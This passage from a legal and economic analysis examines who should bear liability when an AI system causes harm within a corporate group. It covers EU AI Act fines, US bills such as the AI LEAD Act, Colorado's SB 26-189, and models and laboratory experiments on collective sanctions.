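The wording favours the provider. Article 101 mentions neither a group nor an "undertaking", a term that in EU competition law can cover several companies acting as one economic unit. Article 99, on fines for AI systems, applies its percentage "if the offender is an undertaking", according to the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. Legislators referred to groups elsewhere when they amended the Act in July 2026, but the amended Article 101 still does not mention them.

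The argument for basing fines on group turnover comes mainly from data protection law. Danish prosecutors charged ILVA, a furniture retailer in the Lars Larsen Group, with breaking the rules on keeping former customers' data. According to Slaughter and May, they asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner based on the group's turnover, but the lower court set it at 100,000 kroner based on ILVA's own. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the turnover of the whole economic unit may determine the maximum fine, although the actual fine must be proportionate. Ropes & Gray says the ruling applies even where the parent and the other companies were not responsible for the breach. According to Pingen (2025), in *ECJ*, the ruling could set a precedent for the AI Act.

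The precedent may not carry over, however. The court relied on recital 150 in the preamble to the data protection law, which adopts competition law's meaning of "undertaking". Article 101 does not contain that word, so a court would need another basis for reading it the same way.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* describes the ceiling on fines as a percentage of group turnover, while Wilson Sonsini refers to the provider's turnover. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) do not settle the matter, because they do not define turnover. They give the Commission five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and allow it to keep a model off the market in urgent cases before a final decision. On the current text, the provider's own turnover is the safer reading, and the Commission would have to argue for using group turnover.

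A related argument is before the EU's General Court. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It addressed the decision to X.AI Holdings, among others, on the theory that Elon Musk and several of his companies formed a "single economic entity" and were together the provider of X. X.AI Holdings asked the court to annul the decision. It argues, according to the case summary in EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), that the doctrine does not apply to the Digital Services Act, that the Commission failed to show that the companies formed one entity, and that the fine covers a period before X.AI Holdings existed. X's operating company and Musk brought their own cases the same day, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*.

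The Commission was cautious about the amount. It did not base the fine on the revenues of Musk's wider business empire, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). But if the court accepts that a "provider" under one digital law can be a whole economic unit, the Commission will have a much better argument for reading Article 101 the same way.

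A higher maximum fine would not by itself make a parent pay. Under the ILVA ruling, the group's turnover sets the maximum, but the fine is imposed on the company that broke the rules. If that company is as poor as B, it can pay neither €15 million nor €1.5 billion, so the higher maximum adds no deterrence. It would deter only if the Commission could also collect from the parent, so which companies the X decision is addressed to may matter as much as the size of the fine.

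Belonging to a group already affects who supervises an AI system. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, a part of the Commission, now has exclusive supervision of systems where the same provider or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the provider or part of the same undertaking. If the invented case took place in Europe, national authorities would supervise B's assistant, because A made the base model. If P had made the base model, the AI Office would supervise the assistant. The Office would then fine a breach concerning the assistant under Article 99, which refers to undertakings. The Commission would fine a breach concerning the base model under Article 101, which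 does not, so the same group could face two different ceilings on fines for one product.

### Firms that distribute or use a model

Hospital D is the easiest defendant for the patients to find, because it treated them. Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, told the US Senate that victims often sue the party closest to the harm first, even though that party tends to have less money and power to prevent the harm. Arnold recommended joint and several liability because victims rarely know which firm was at fault. The larger firms could then bargain among themselves over who should bear the cost. Arnold also wanted to limit contracts that let powerful developers pass the blame to smaller companies.

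The ARCH Act largely exempts firms like D, because it excludes deployers, distributors and cloud providers that are independent of the developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion template, covers the whole "value chain" of developers, distributors and deployers, and it applies to ordinary injuries as well as catastrophes. It would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. To avoid liability, A would have to prove that someone else had substantially altered the model in a way A could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration had caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count as a substantial alteration. B could also be a manufacturer if it had materially improved the model's capabilities, because this template, unlike the ARCH Act, sets no minimum amount of training for a firm that develops or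 controls a frontier model. As under the ARCH Act, B could still argue that an assistant for a single task is not a frontier model.

D would be liable only if the model was defective and D's own acts or omissions were a proximate cause of the injuries. For example, D might have ignored B's warning that pharmacists should double-check certain drugs. The amount D would then owe is unclear, because the template makes each party jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause. This could mean that D could owe all $50 million once its conduct is found to be a proximate cause, or that D would owe only $5 million for its 10% of the fault, which is hardly joint and several liability. A legislature that adopted the template would do well to specify which meaning it intends.

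Courts would divide the loss partly by each defendant's access to information about the model's risks, which should help D. Developers would also have to keep test results and logs for six years. If they could not produce them, a court could assume that the missing records would have counted against them. A would therefore have more to lose by withholding the records that patients need to prove their case.

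The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, starts from the opposite position, that a deployer is not normally liable just for using a system. A deployer is liable as a developer if it causes harm by substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it. If the deployer did neither, and the developer is a party to the case and can pay, the court must dismiss the deployer from the case. The bill will lapse if it has not become law by early January 2027.

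But section 302(a) makes an exception when the developer is not in the case because it is insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise out of reach. The court may then hold the deployer liable "to the same extent that the developer would have been". Suppose B had gone bankrupt before the patients sued. D, which had used the assistant exactly as B intended, could owe whatever B would have owed, up to the full $50 million. D could claim the money back from B, but a bankrupt company would repay little of it. D might point to A as another developer with the means to pay, but it is hard to know whether that would work, because the rule refers to "the developer" as though there were only one.

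There is a reasonable case for this. Hospitals choose their suppliers, and one that might have to pay in place of a bankrupt developer will ask whether the developer has enough money or insurance. Patients, who have no say in the choice, are also more likely to be compensated. But hospitals might stop buying from small developers, including careful ones, and D would pay for an error it had no practical way to find.

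P does better under this bill than D. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "owns" an AI system, but B owns the assistant, and P only owns shares in B. P would therefore not be a developer unless it had helped design or produce the assistant. As a result, a hospital might pay for everything and a parent nothing, even though, of the two, only the parent could have ordered more testing.

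In 2019, an expert group proposed a different test in non-binding advice to the European Commission. The test would apply when several firms cooperate to supply the parts of a "commercial and technological unit" and the victim can show that one of the parts caused the damage but not which one. All of the firms would then be jointly and severally liable. To decide whether the parts form a unit, a court would consider whether the firms marketed them together, how much the parts depend on each other technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is.

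This fits the case where it is unclear whether the drug error came from A's base model or B's fine-tuning. The assistant cannot work without the base model, which suggests that the two form a unit. But A offered the model to everyone and did not sell the assistant with B, which suggests two products. If A had advertised B's assistant to hospitals as a partner product, the patients would have a much stronger case. D supplied neither part, so it would be outside the unit, as would P and S.

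### The case against joint liability

Colorado legislators argued over whether developers and deployers should be liable for each other when an AI system discriminates, for instance in hiring. In August 2025 Robert Rodriguez, the Democrat who leads the state senate, proposed joint and several liability for both. According to TSS Colorado's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*, a developer would have shared the deployer's liability if the deployer used the system for its advertised purpose, used it in a way the developer intended or could reasonably anticipate, or did not materially alter the output with its own data and judgment. Rodriguez worried that people would otherwise sue an employer for bias that came from a developer's software, even though the employer might not know everything about what it had bought.

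He asked Adams Price, who chaired the board of the Colorado Technology Association, whether a developer should be liable if a customer uses its system as intended, without modifying it, and the system causes harm. Price replied that "someone should have liability", but not both the developer and the customer. A developer has no relationship with a job applicant, for example, and cannot see how the employer is using the system. Rachel Beck of the Colorado Chamber Foundation said that developers and deployers each wanted to be responsible for the parts they controlled. Business groups also warned that employers might leave discriminatory decisions to software vendors. The state government, which also uses AI systems, was concerned that it could have to pay for a vendor's misuse.

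Price's argument is weakest where an employer uses a hiring tool exactly as advertised, since the developer decided what to advertise. It is stronger in the last of the three situations, where a developer could have been liable for a use it never intended or foresaw, just because the employer passed on the system's output unchanged.

Rodriguez withdrew the amendment to keep negotiating, and the developers eventually got most of what they wanted. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, replacing the state's 2024 AI law before it took effect. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported broad support from both parties. Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that courts applying the new statute divide fault between developer and deployer by their relative responsibility, with no joint and several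 liability beyond what existing law provides. A developer is not liable for uses outside those it intended or documented. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the worker would generally not receive the developer's share of the award.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have given developers more protection than that. A frontier developer that had published reports on safety and transparency would not have been liable for very large harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. This would appeal to developers because they would know in advance what they had to do. But a developer can publish a report and still be careless. If A had negligently missed the drug error, and the harm was large enough for the protection to apply, the patients could seek compensation only from B and D.

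### Compared with feuds over izzat

Most of these bills and laws apply to a firm only if it contributed to the harm or controlled the work that caused it. S did neither, and only the vetoed California clause might have applied to it. The comparison below shows how these rules differ from a feud.

| | Feuds over izzat | AI bills and laws |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An insult, an injury or a killing | Harm from an AI model or system; for EU fines, a breach of the AI Act |
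| Required link | Kinship or sworn friendship, even if the person took no part | Usually a contribution to the harm or control over AI development; under the AI LEAD Act, sometimes only use of the product |
| Who enforces | The injured family | Courts, when victims or attorneys general sue; the European Commission |
| Limit on the penalty | Nothing that binds the avengers; custom may fix a sum if the families settle | Usually the victims' loss; for fines, a statutory ceiling |
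| Way out | Arbitration or payment; in parts of Pakistan, handing over a girl | Showing that one's part was too remote or that someone else altered the model; for some deployers, a developer that can pay |
| How it ends | Often in a settlement; in the Punjab feud, with most of the leading men dead or in prison | A judgment, a settlement or the end of a time limit |

The analogy fails first because the penalties have different purposes. A family that avenges a killing is restoring its own standing, and killing the killer's brother may do that nearly as well as killing the killer. D's patients need $50 million. Once they have it, they have no reason to pursue anyone else, and A's owners have no duty to injure them in return for A's payment. Lawsuits do spread to other firms when the main defendant runs out of money, but they reach firms that can pay and have some legal link to the harm, and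 they stop when the loss is covered.

Kinship is also a poor analogy for model lineage. A model can inherit a flaw from the one it came from, which gives a regulator a reason to examine related models. Avengers have no such reason to attack a murderer's brother, since one brother's crime does not make the other more likely to have committed one.

The closest resemblance is between the AI LEAD Act's stand-in rule and the power in the Frontier Crimes Regulations to act against a missing suspect's tribe. Both make someone within reach answer for someone out of reach. But the hospital is much better placed than the tribesmen were, because it chose its supplier, would owe no more than the supplier would have owed, and could defend itself in court.

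## Why a shared penalty might make affiliates police one another

Governments that punish a whole tribe for one member's offence assume that the other members can affect the outcome. Liptak's *Is the group responsible for the individual's crime?* describes how the Pakistani army told tribal elders near the Afghan border to hand over 72 men wanted for sheltering members of Al Qaeda, or soldiers would demolish houses in their town. The threat could work only if the elders were able to find the men and make them surrender.

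In "Collective Sanctions" (2003), the American law professor Daryl Levinson made a general version of this argument. He wrote that a state may have grounds to punish innocent members of a group because they may be "in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals" (quoted by Liptak). The threat of a penalty gives them a reason to use that position. Posner said much the same about families in societies without a state. In Levinson's version there is a state, but it knows less about the wrongdoer than the people around him do.

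Lending provides a gentler example. As Dillbary and Miceli explain, the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh could not tell which villagers were creditworthy, but their neighbours could. It let villagers form small groups in which each borrower guaranteed the others' loans. Each borrower therefore had a reason to choose reliable partners and make sure they repaid.

Chapkovski's *Strike one hundred to educate one* found collective sanctions ineffective overall in a laboratory test, but it also sets out the theory behind them. Chapkovski notes that group members may police and inform on one another, and may also influence a wrongdoer simply because he cares what happens to them. Nakao and Chai's *Criminal conflict as collective punishment* (2011) gives a harsher version of this as one possible reason why avengers attack a culprit's group, which is that losing a brother may hurt the culprit more than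 any penalty on himself.

*Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* concludes that modern explanations like these account for only a small subset of the collective punishments the Athenians used.

### A parent, a subsidiary and a sister company

Suppose, using different figures from the hospital case, that a subsidiary in a corporate group runs an AI system that could cause $100 million of harm. Taking care, by testing the system properly, costs $2 million and cuts the probability of harm from 5% to 1%, which prevents $4 million of expected harm. But the subsidiary has only $20 million in assets to lose, so care saves it $0.8 million (4% of $20 million). Because this is less than the $2 million cost, the subsidiary takes no care.

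If the law makes the parent liable for the full loss, the tests save the parent $4 million. It can pay for them itself and still come out $2 million ahead, so it orders them.

Now suppose the law charges a sister company instead. The sister company has no say in how the subsidiary operates. It can pay for the harm afterwards but cannot prevent it, so the probability stays at 5%.

The parent might step in to protect the sister company's money. If the sister company can pay $80 million and the parent owns all of it, an accident costs the parent the same $100 million as before, counting the subsidiary's own assets, so the parent orders the tests. But the charge then works only because the parent bears the loss. If outside investors own 40% of the sister company, they lose $32 million in an accident their company could not prevent. Charging the parent directly would spare those investors and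 give the parent no reason to sell or spin off the sister company.

Roman law dealt with a similar problem in households. Miceli's *Collective Responsibility* explains that the head of a household was liable for wrongs by his sons and slaves, but could hand over the wrongdoer instead of paying. He usually lost this option if he had taken part in the wrong. The option capped his loss at the value of the son or slave to him, which also limited his reason to prevent wrongs. Limited liability does the same for a parent company. If the parent can give up a $20 million subsidiary instead of paying the $100 million debt, care is again worth only $0.8 million to it.

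### What an affiliate needs before it will act

The parent in this example knows that the subsidiary has skipped the tests and can order them at will. Many affiliates know less and control less. Let *k* be the chance that an affiliate learns in time that care is missing, and *c* the chance that it can then make the wrongdoer take care. Let *q*₀ be the probability of harm without care and *q*₁ the probability with it. The affiliate pays a penalty *F* if harm occurs and a penalty *G* if it does not, and spends *m* on trying to prevent the harm, whether or not it succeeds. Trying is worthwhile if

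*kc*(*q*₀ − *q*₁)(*F* − *G*) > *m*.

For the parent, *k* and *c* are both 1, *G* is zero, and the left-hand side is $4 million. Suppose the parent has an 80% chance of noticing the missing tests and a 60% chance of getting its way, perhaps because the subsidiary's founders have kept control of its engineering. Its effort succeeds 48% of the time and saves it an average of $1.92 million. That is less than the $2 million it costs, so the parent does nothing. For the sister company, *c* is zero, so no penalty can make the left-hand side positive.

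The formula also shows why the penalty should fall only after an offence. If a regulator would bar the whole group from public contracts on mere suspicion, costing the parent $60 million even if no one was harmed, then *F* − *G* is only $40 million. Care then saves the parent $1.6 million, which is too little for even a parent with full control to pay for it. Similarly, a tribe has no reason to look for a fugitive if it expects soldiers to demolish its houses whatever it does.

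An enforcer can strengthen the incentive by lowering the penalty for affiliates that took precautions or reported a danger. Suppose the parent that succeeds 48% of the time would owe $10 million less after an accident if it could show it had pressed for the tests. If it presses for them, the chance of an accident is still 3.08%, so the reduction saves it another $0.31 million on average. Its total saving rises to $2.23 million, which is enough to make it press for the tests.

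Relief can also reward steps that achieve nothing. If the sister company could cut its bill by $50 million by showing that it had "taken precautions", it would be willing to spend up to $2.5 million on policies and memos that had no effect on the subsidiary. Relief should therefore depend on steps that could have changed the outcome. For a company without control over the subsidiary, the most useful step may be to report problems. If its staff hear that the subsidiary has skipped its tests, they can tell a regulator with the power to require those tests. But the sister company's directors owe their jobs to the parent, so they may need protection from retaliation as well as relief.

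### Free-riding in larger groups

In Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci's model of the clan, each member has less reason to prevent wrongs as the group grows. The same is true of companies that share a liability. If two affiliates could each order the tests and would split the $100 million equally, testing would save each of them $2 million, which just covers the cost. If three affiliates shared the liability, testing would save each of them only $1.33 million, so none would pay for the tests alone. They could divide the cost, but each does best if the others pay.

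Dillbary and Miceli point out that this dilution occurs when the sanction is compensation, because victims cannot collect more than they lost. A criminal penalty, however, can apply in full to every member. Each affiliate then has the whole $4 million at stake, but it may still hope that another will pay for the tests.

Suppose two affiliates each face the full penalty, either can buy the tests for $2 million, and neither can see what the other is doing. If one were sure to pay, the other would not bother. Where both are uncertain, the outcome is stable only if each finds paying and waiting equally costly. Paying costs $2 million for certain, while waiting adds $4 million to its expected loss if nobody else pays, so the chance that nobody else pays must be one half. With *g* affiliates, the chance that nobody at all pays is then

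(1/2)^(*g*/(*g* − 1)).

The chance that no one buys the tests is 25% with two affiliates and about 46% with ten. Extending the penalty to eight more companies therefore raises that chance, even though total penalties are five times as large. The affiliates could avoid this by agreeing on who is responsible, but a legislature can assign responsibility for them by penalizing the affiliate with the most control.

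### When the enforcer does not know who did it

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows whose system failed. *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty* (Miceli and Segerson, 2004) analyses the case in which a single offender hides in a group of innocent people. The enforcer can either investigate and fine one suspect, who may be innocent, or fine the whole group. Fining the whole group is certain to reach the offender and saves the cost of detection, but it also punishes all the innocent members.

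Let *N* be the number of people in the smallest group that is certain to contain the offender. Let *F* be the fine, *e* the cost of an investigation, and *p* the probability that it picks out the offender. *B(F)* is the value to society of fining the offender, which is highest when the fine fits the offence, and *σ* is the cost to society of each dollar taken from an innocent person. If the aim is fair punishment for an offence that has already happened, fining one suspect is worth

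*pB(F)* − (1 − *p*)*σF* − *e*,

and fining the whole group is worth

*B(F)* − (*N* − 1)*σF*.

In an invented example, one of four firms has caused harm. A $10 million fine on the right firm is worth $8 million to society, and *σ* is 0.2. Fining all four is worth $2 million, because the three innocent firms' fines cost society $6 million. Fining one at random is worth only $0.5 million. An investigation that costs $1 million and is right 90% of the time is worth $6 million after its cost. But if it cost $6 million, it would be worth only $1 million, and fining all four would be the best choice. Miceli and Segerson think this helps to explain why ancient societies, which had no specialised police, punished groups so often.

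The ranking changes if the aim is deterrence. A firm deciding whether to cut corners considers only its expected fine. Fining one of the four firms $40 million at random therefore deters as well as fining each firm $10 million, and takes the same amount from innocent firms on average. An enforcer that can investigate does better by concentrating the fine on the most likely suspect. Miceli and Segerson found that fining the group never beats individual punishment on this measure.

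That result depends on a single firm being able to pay $40 million. In Dillbary and Miceli's later model, the enforcer also chooses *n*, the number of people to punish. If it picks them at random, the offender is among them with probability *n*/*N*. To make the expected fine equal the harm *h*, the enforcer must therefore set

*nF* = *Nh*.

Their example is a protest at which one of 200 people breaks a shop window worth $500. The enforcer could fine all 200 people $500 each, fine 50 of them $2,000 each, or fine one person $100,000. Each person's expected fine is $500 in all three cases. If the poorest protester can pay no more than $2,000, the enforcer has to fine at least 50 people. If the poorest can pay only $400, even fining everyone that amount deters too little.

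Dillbary and Miceli then calculate the average number of innocent people punished as *n* − *p*, where *n* is the number of people punished and *p* is now the chance that the offender is among them. With ten people and a 70% chance of including the offender, the average is 9.3. Suppose the enforcer halves the group from 50 to 25 and doubles the fine from $500 to $1,000. The total fines stay the same, but because the enforcer drops the least likely suspects first, the chance of including the offender falls by less than half. The enforcer can therefore spend less on detection without weakening deterrence. Once wrongful punishment is treated as a harm, the best policy is to keep narrowing the group and raising the fine until one suspect remains or the fine reaches its limit.

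They also treat revoking a licence as a sanction with no downside. That is a poor assumption for an AI product that people rely on, such as the prescription assistant in the hospital case.

Both models suit cases like the drug error, which might have come from A's base model or B's fine-tuning. But they leave out most of Levinson's argument, because the innocent members do nothing except pay. Dillbary and Miceli deliberately set aside the possibility that members will inform on the offender. Miceli and Segerson include it in an extension, where a larger fine makes the group more likely to hand the offender over. This effect strengthens the case for group punishment, although a sufficiently accurate investigation still does better. Miceli and Segerson also warn that members can escape a fine by handing over someone who is not the offender.

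### Silence and resistance

In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient was injured during an operation and could not prove who had caused the injury. The medical staff presumably knew but would not testify against one another. A California court allowed the patient to collect from them jointly. This gave the others a reason to name the person responsible, who still had little reason to confess.

The legal scholar Saul Levmore considered a tougher rule, which Miceli explains in *Collective Responsibility*. If the injury cost $500, the court could threaten to charge each person in the operating room $600 unless the guilty one confessed. The guilty person would then save $100 by confessing and paying the $500. But the guilty person may doubt that a court would take $600 from each of several innocent colleagues. If everyone stays silent and the court carries out its threat, the innocent pay even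 more than they would have under the original ruling.

A shared penalty can also give affiliates a reason to hide evidence. Suppose the subsidiary's system has caused $100 million of harm. Investigators have a 60% chance of tracing the harm to the system on their own, and a 95% chance if the parent gives them its test records. If only the subsidiary is liable, the parent can lose no more than its $20 million investment, so withholding the records saves it $7 million on average. Making the parent liable for the full $100 million led it to order tests before the accident, but also raises the average saving from withholding the records to $35 million.

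Concealment also weakens the original incentive to take care. If a failure has a 60% chance of being traced, care saves the parent $2.4 million and is still worth the cost. If the parent could push that chance below 50%, care would save it less than $2 million, and hiding the evidence would be cheaper than running the tests.

Reducing liability for a parent that reports can solve this. If a parent that hands over its records owes no more than about $63 million, it does at least as well by cooperating as by staying silent. The discount need not weaken deterrence, because a silent parent would have expected to pay $60 million anyway. But victims would receive less than the full $100 million. To avoid this, a legislature could instead add a fine of at least $58 million for a parent caught withholding records, provided the parent could pay it. The Future of Life Institute's product liability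 template takes a similar approach by letting courts hold missing logs against a developer.

Affiliates may also resist openly. *Collective Sanctions and the Creation of Prisoner's Dilemma Norms* (Heckathorn, 1988) argues that a group facing a collective sanction can comply, remain passive or revolt, and that any of the three may be rational. The sanction is stable only if members have a stronger incentive to comply than to remain passive or revolt. Which response is best depends partly on the group's size and cohesion.

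Doing nothing costs the parent $5 million in expected liability. Ordering care costs it $3 million, with $2 million for tests and $1 million for the remaining risk. Suppose it could instead spend $1.5 million on lawyers and lobbyists, leaving a 40% chance that the liability rule survives. Adding the $2 million in expected liability that remains, fighting the rule would cost $3.5 million, so the parent orders care. But if five corporate groups in the same position split the bill for fighting the rule, the cost to each falls to $2.3 million. They will then fight the rule together, and none will pay for tests.

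The ability to act together helps a group police its members, but it can also help the group oppose the enforcer. *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* reports computer simulations in which rewards for serving the common good led groups to enforce norms that worked against it. *Are Collective Punishment Policies Doomed to Backfire?* (2025) draws on cases including Western sanctions on Russia to argue that penalties aimed at a whole group tend to strengthen its shared identity. Companies have weaker loyalties than nations or families, but they can still coordinate their opposition through a shared lawyer.

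### Penalising people who did nothing

A shared penalty may be wrong even if it works. George Fletcher, a law professor whom Liptak quotes, accepts that tribes may have a duty to help the government but denies that this allows soldiers to coerce a tribe with mass destruction. Avia Pasternak of the University of Essex separates whether a group can deserve punishment from whether its members may suffer for belonging to it. Showing that a corporate group can deserve punishment therefore does not settle whether a state may bar S from hospital contracts, which would put its bookkeepers' jobs at risk in order to influence managers they have never met.

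Levinson answers that the people who bear such penalties are often not "truly innocent". Someone who could have stopped a crime, warned others or reported it, but did not, may not be much better than the offender. This is a good reply for a parent company that knew its subsidiary had skipped the tests, but it fails for the sister company and for children living in the houses that the Pakistani army threatened to demolish. Those who had the knowledge and control to prevent the harm are also the ones a penalty can deter, so in these cases the moral reply and the deterrence argument apply to the same affiliates.

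Another reply is that members consented to the risk. Grameen borrowers chose their partners and knew the terms before borrowing. Consent may also make the sanction work better. In the experiment in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, cooperation rose under a collective punishment that members had committed themselves to. A parent that buys an AI company under a known liability rule has consented in a similar way. But nobody chooses the family they are born into, and a developer that sells access to its model has not agreed to answer for everything its customers do. S is in its corporate group only because P bought or created it, so S's staff and lenders may have had no say.

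An affiliate that benefits from a risky activity may fairly bear some of the activity's costs. If the subsidiary had paid its parent $30 million in dividends, that would be a strong reason for the parent to pay the victims that amount. It would be a weaker reason to charge the parent the other $70 million, unless the parent had expected much larger profits in future. It would be no reason to charge a sister company that received nothing.

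The last reply is that the affiliate is paying compensation, not being punished. Miceli and Segerson observe that modern law mostly uses group liability for compensation, as when an employer is liable for its staff. If a court later finds that the wrong party paid, it can order the money returned, whereas a year's ban from hospital contracts is much harder to undo. But calling the payment compensation does not explain why S should make it rather than some rich company outside the group.

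## Tests of whether affiliates police one another

If Levinson is right, people who share a penalty will watch and restrain one another. Researchers have tested parts of this idea on students playing games for money, small borrowers in the Philippines and American factories. None of the tests involved an AI company, and the members of the groups studied had very different amounts of power over one another. A parent company can give its subsidiary orders, but a sister company or a customer usually cannot, so a result for parents may not hold for the others.

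### Fining three students for one student's fault

The laboratory tests use a public goods game, in which each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common project that pays everyone equally. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their tokens and free-riding on the others' contributions.

Chapkovski had 108 Columbia University students play this game in fixed groups of three for 15 rounds. Each student received 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed to the project returned half a token to every member. Each round, a computer had a one-in-three chance of checking the group. If it found that a student had contributed 10 tokens or fewer, it took seven tokens from that student under individual sanctions, or seven from each of the three students under collective sanctions. In some groups, students could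 then pay one token to take two from another member.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Individual sanctions | Collective sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Students could not punish one another | 8.20 | 8.06 |
| Students could punish one another | 11.35 | 10.03 |

When the students had the means to punish one another, collective sanctions did slightly worse than individual ones. Contributions fell short of the required 11 tokens 36% of the time under collective sanctions, compared with 31% under individual sanctions. If a shared penalty makes people police one another, collective sanctions should have done better.

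It is less certain that collective sanctions did any harm. The comparison with peer punishment covers only 19 groups, and the statistical test appears to treat each student's 15 decisions as unrelated. When Chapkovski ran a regression that allowed for repeated decisions by the same student, the overall difference between collective and individual sanctions was too small to distinguish from chance. Oddly, with peer punishment, men contributed more than women under collective sanctions (14.7 tokens versus 8.1) but less than women under individual sanctions. The experiment was not designed to study gender and had too few groups to explain this difference. Every group faced some kind of sanction, so the results do not show whether a collective sanction is better than none.

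The fine was too small to change a selfish student's behaviour. Contributing 11 tokens cost a student 5.5 tokens after the project's return, but avoided an expected fine of only 2.3. Other students could have closed this gap of about 3.2 tokens by threatening to spend two tokens on punishment, which would have cost a free-rider four. The small fine explains why contributions were low under both systems, but not why students facing a collective fine failed to close the gap themselves.

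Resentment may be part of the answer, since most participants called collective sanctions unfair, and those who thought their rules fairer contributed more. But the students gave these ratings after playing, so a bad experience may have shaped their opinion of the rules. One result favoured collective sanctions. Under them, students whom the computer caught tended to comply for a while afterwards, whereas those caught under individual sanctions contributed less in the next round.

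### A penalty that members choose in advance

*Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* reports a more favourable result from 79 groups of four that played 50 rounds. Each round, players received 20 tokens and could contribute all of them or none. Each contribution paid 10 tokens to every member. Everyone knew the group's total contribution, but their only information about who had contributed was a signal that was wrong 40% of the time.

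The researchers compared several kinds of punishment. In some groups, players could punish individuals after seeing the signals, paying five tokens to take 15 from someone else. In others, each player said after the round whether to punish the whole group, and the computer picked one player's answer at random. If that answer was yes, every member lost 20 tokens. In two further versions, players committed themselves before anyone contributed. In the collective version, they said whether everyone should lose 20 tokens if even one member failed to contribute. The computer again picked one player's answer, and announced it to the group before the round began.

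Over the last ten rounds, players contributed about 34% of the time with no punishment, 29% with individual punishment and 30% with collective punishment after the event. Commitment raised the rate to 50% for individual punishment and to between 62% and 66% for collective punishment, depending on the calculation. Making the penalty collective therefore made almost no difference without commitment. With commitment, players contributed more often under collective punishment than under individual punishment, but the evidence for that difference is weak (*p* = 0.09).

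Commitment could help because a player's best choice depends on what the others do. If the other three members contribute, a player who joins them earns 40 tokens. One who holds back keeps 20 tokens and earns 30 from the project but loses 20 to the penalty, leaving 30, so contributing is better. But if one of the others holds back, the penalty applies anyway, and the player ends up with 10 tokens by contributing or 20 by holding back. A group under this rule can therefore settle into full cooperation or none, depending on what its members expect of one another.

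Players contributed 81% of the time when the collective rule was in force and 43% of the time when their group had the option but the rule was not in force. That comparison overstates the rule's effect, because cooperative groups were more likely to want it. Whose answer counted was chosen at random, so it is fairer to compare groups with the same level of support for the rule. In groups where two of the four members wanted it, the contribution rate was 76% with the rule and 43% without it. With three in favour, the rates were 92% and 56%. With only one in favour, the rule made no clear difference to contributions. Average earnings in those groups were 33.8 tokens with the rule and 37.8 without it, though that gap could be due to chance.

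Under the collective rule, however, players could not punish or restrain a particular member. They contributed because their own failure would have triggered the penalty. This is evidence that a shared penalty can improve each member's own conduct, but not that members will police one another, which a law that penalizes P for B's failure relies on.

### Why the experiments disagree

One difference is the size of the penalty. In the second experiment, a player gained 10 tokens by free-riding, and each member of a committed group was certain to lose 20. In Chapkovski's experiment, the expected fine was less than half of what a student saved by breaking the rule.

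Individual punishment was also a much stronger alternative in Chapkovski's experiment, because the computer identified rule-breakers perfectly and an individual fine never fell on an innocent student. In the second experiment, the signals were so unreliable that punishing individuals often meant punishing contributors. A collective penalty is more useful when nobody can tell who is at fault, as Miceli and Segerson's model also implies.

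The length of the games may matter too. Over the first 25 rounds of the second experiment, groups with the option of committed collective punishment contributed no more than groups without punishment. The benefit appeared later, and Chapkovski's game stopped after 15 rounds.

The experiment's design does not show whether consent produced the better result. Players who committed to punishment had chosen it, but they also knew before contributing that it would follow automatically. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* acknowledges that it cannot separate these effects. It cites an earlier experiment in which Nalbantian and Schotter imposed a similar collective penalty and contributions declined over time. That decline supports the idea that choice matters, although the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

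Other experiments also had mixed results. Chapkovski describes one by Eric Dickson in which a group member could punish the others collectively. This briefly improved cooperation when the punisher gained from the group's success and reduced it when the punisher's interests were opposed to the group's. Enrique Fatas and colleagues found that excluding a random member from the project's proceeds when the group fell short raised cooperation, even though participants thought it unfair. But the chance of exclusion rose with the number of violators, which gave players a direct reason to cooperate. In a game about corruption, threatening all bribe-taking officials with a collective sanction did not stop them from taking bribes.

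A law on AI liability would share features with both main experiments. A legislature would impose it on firms that had not asked for it, and a firm would pay only if somebody traced the harm, much as Chapkovski's students lost tokens only if the computer checked. But the penalty could be far larger than what a firm saves by skipping tests, as it was for the committed groups.

The players were also equals, and none could order another to contribute. Similarly, B can complain about A's base model or switch to another, but it cannot make A run a test. A also has little power over B, because it has already released the model. If A supplied the model through its own servers, it could threaten to end B's access. S is in a worse position than the players, who could lower the risk of a penalty by contributing.

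### Who pays to find the culprit?

Before members can restrain a wrongdoer, one of them has to find out who it is. In *Peers or Police?*, DeAngelo and Gee (2018) studied who would pay to find this out. They had 272 students play a public goods game in groups of four for ten rounds. The penalties always fell on individuals, so the experiment did not test collective sanctions, but a group that shares a penalty also needs to identify the wrongdoer.

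Under peer detection, a student could pay $1 for a two-thirds chance of catching one particular neighbour who had held money back. Under group detection, all four students had to pledge $1 each for the same chance of catching every member who had held money back. If anyone refused, the others got their dollars back and nobody learned anything.

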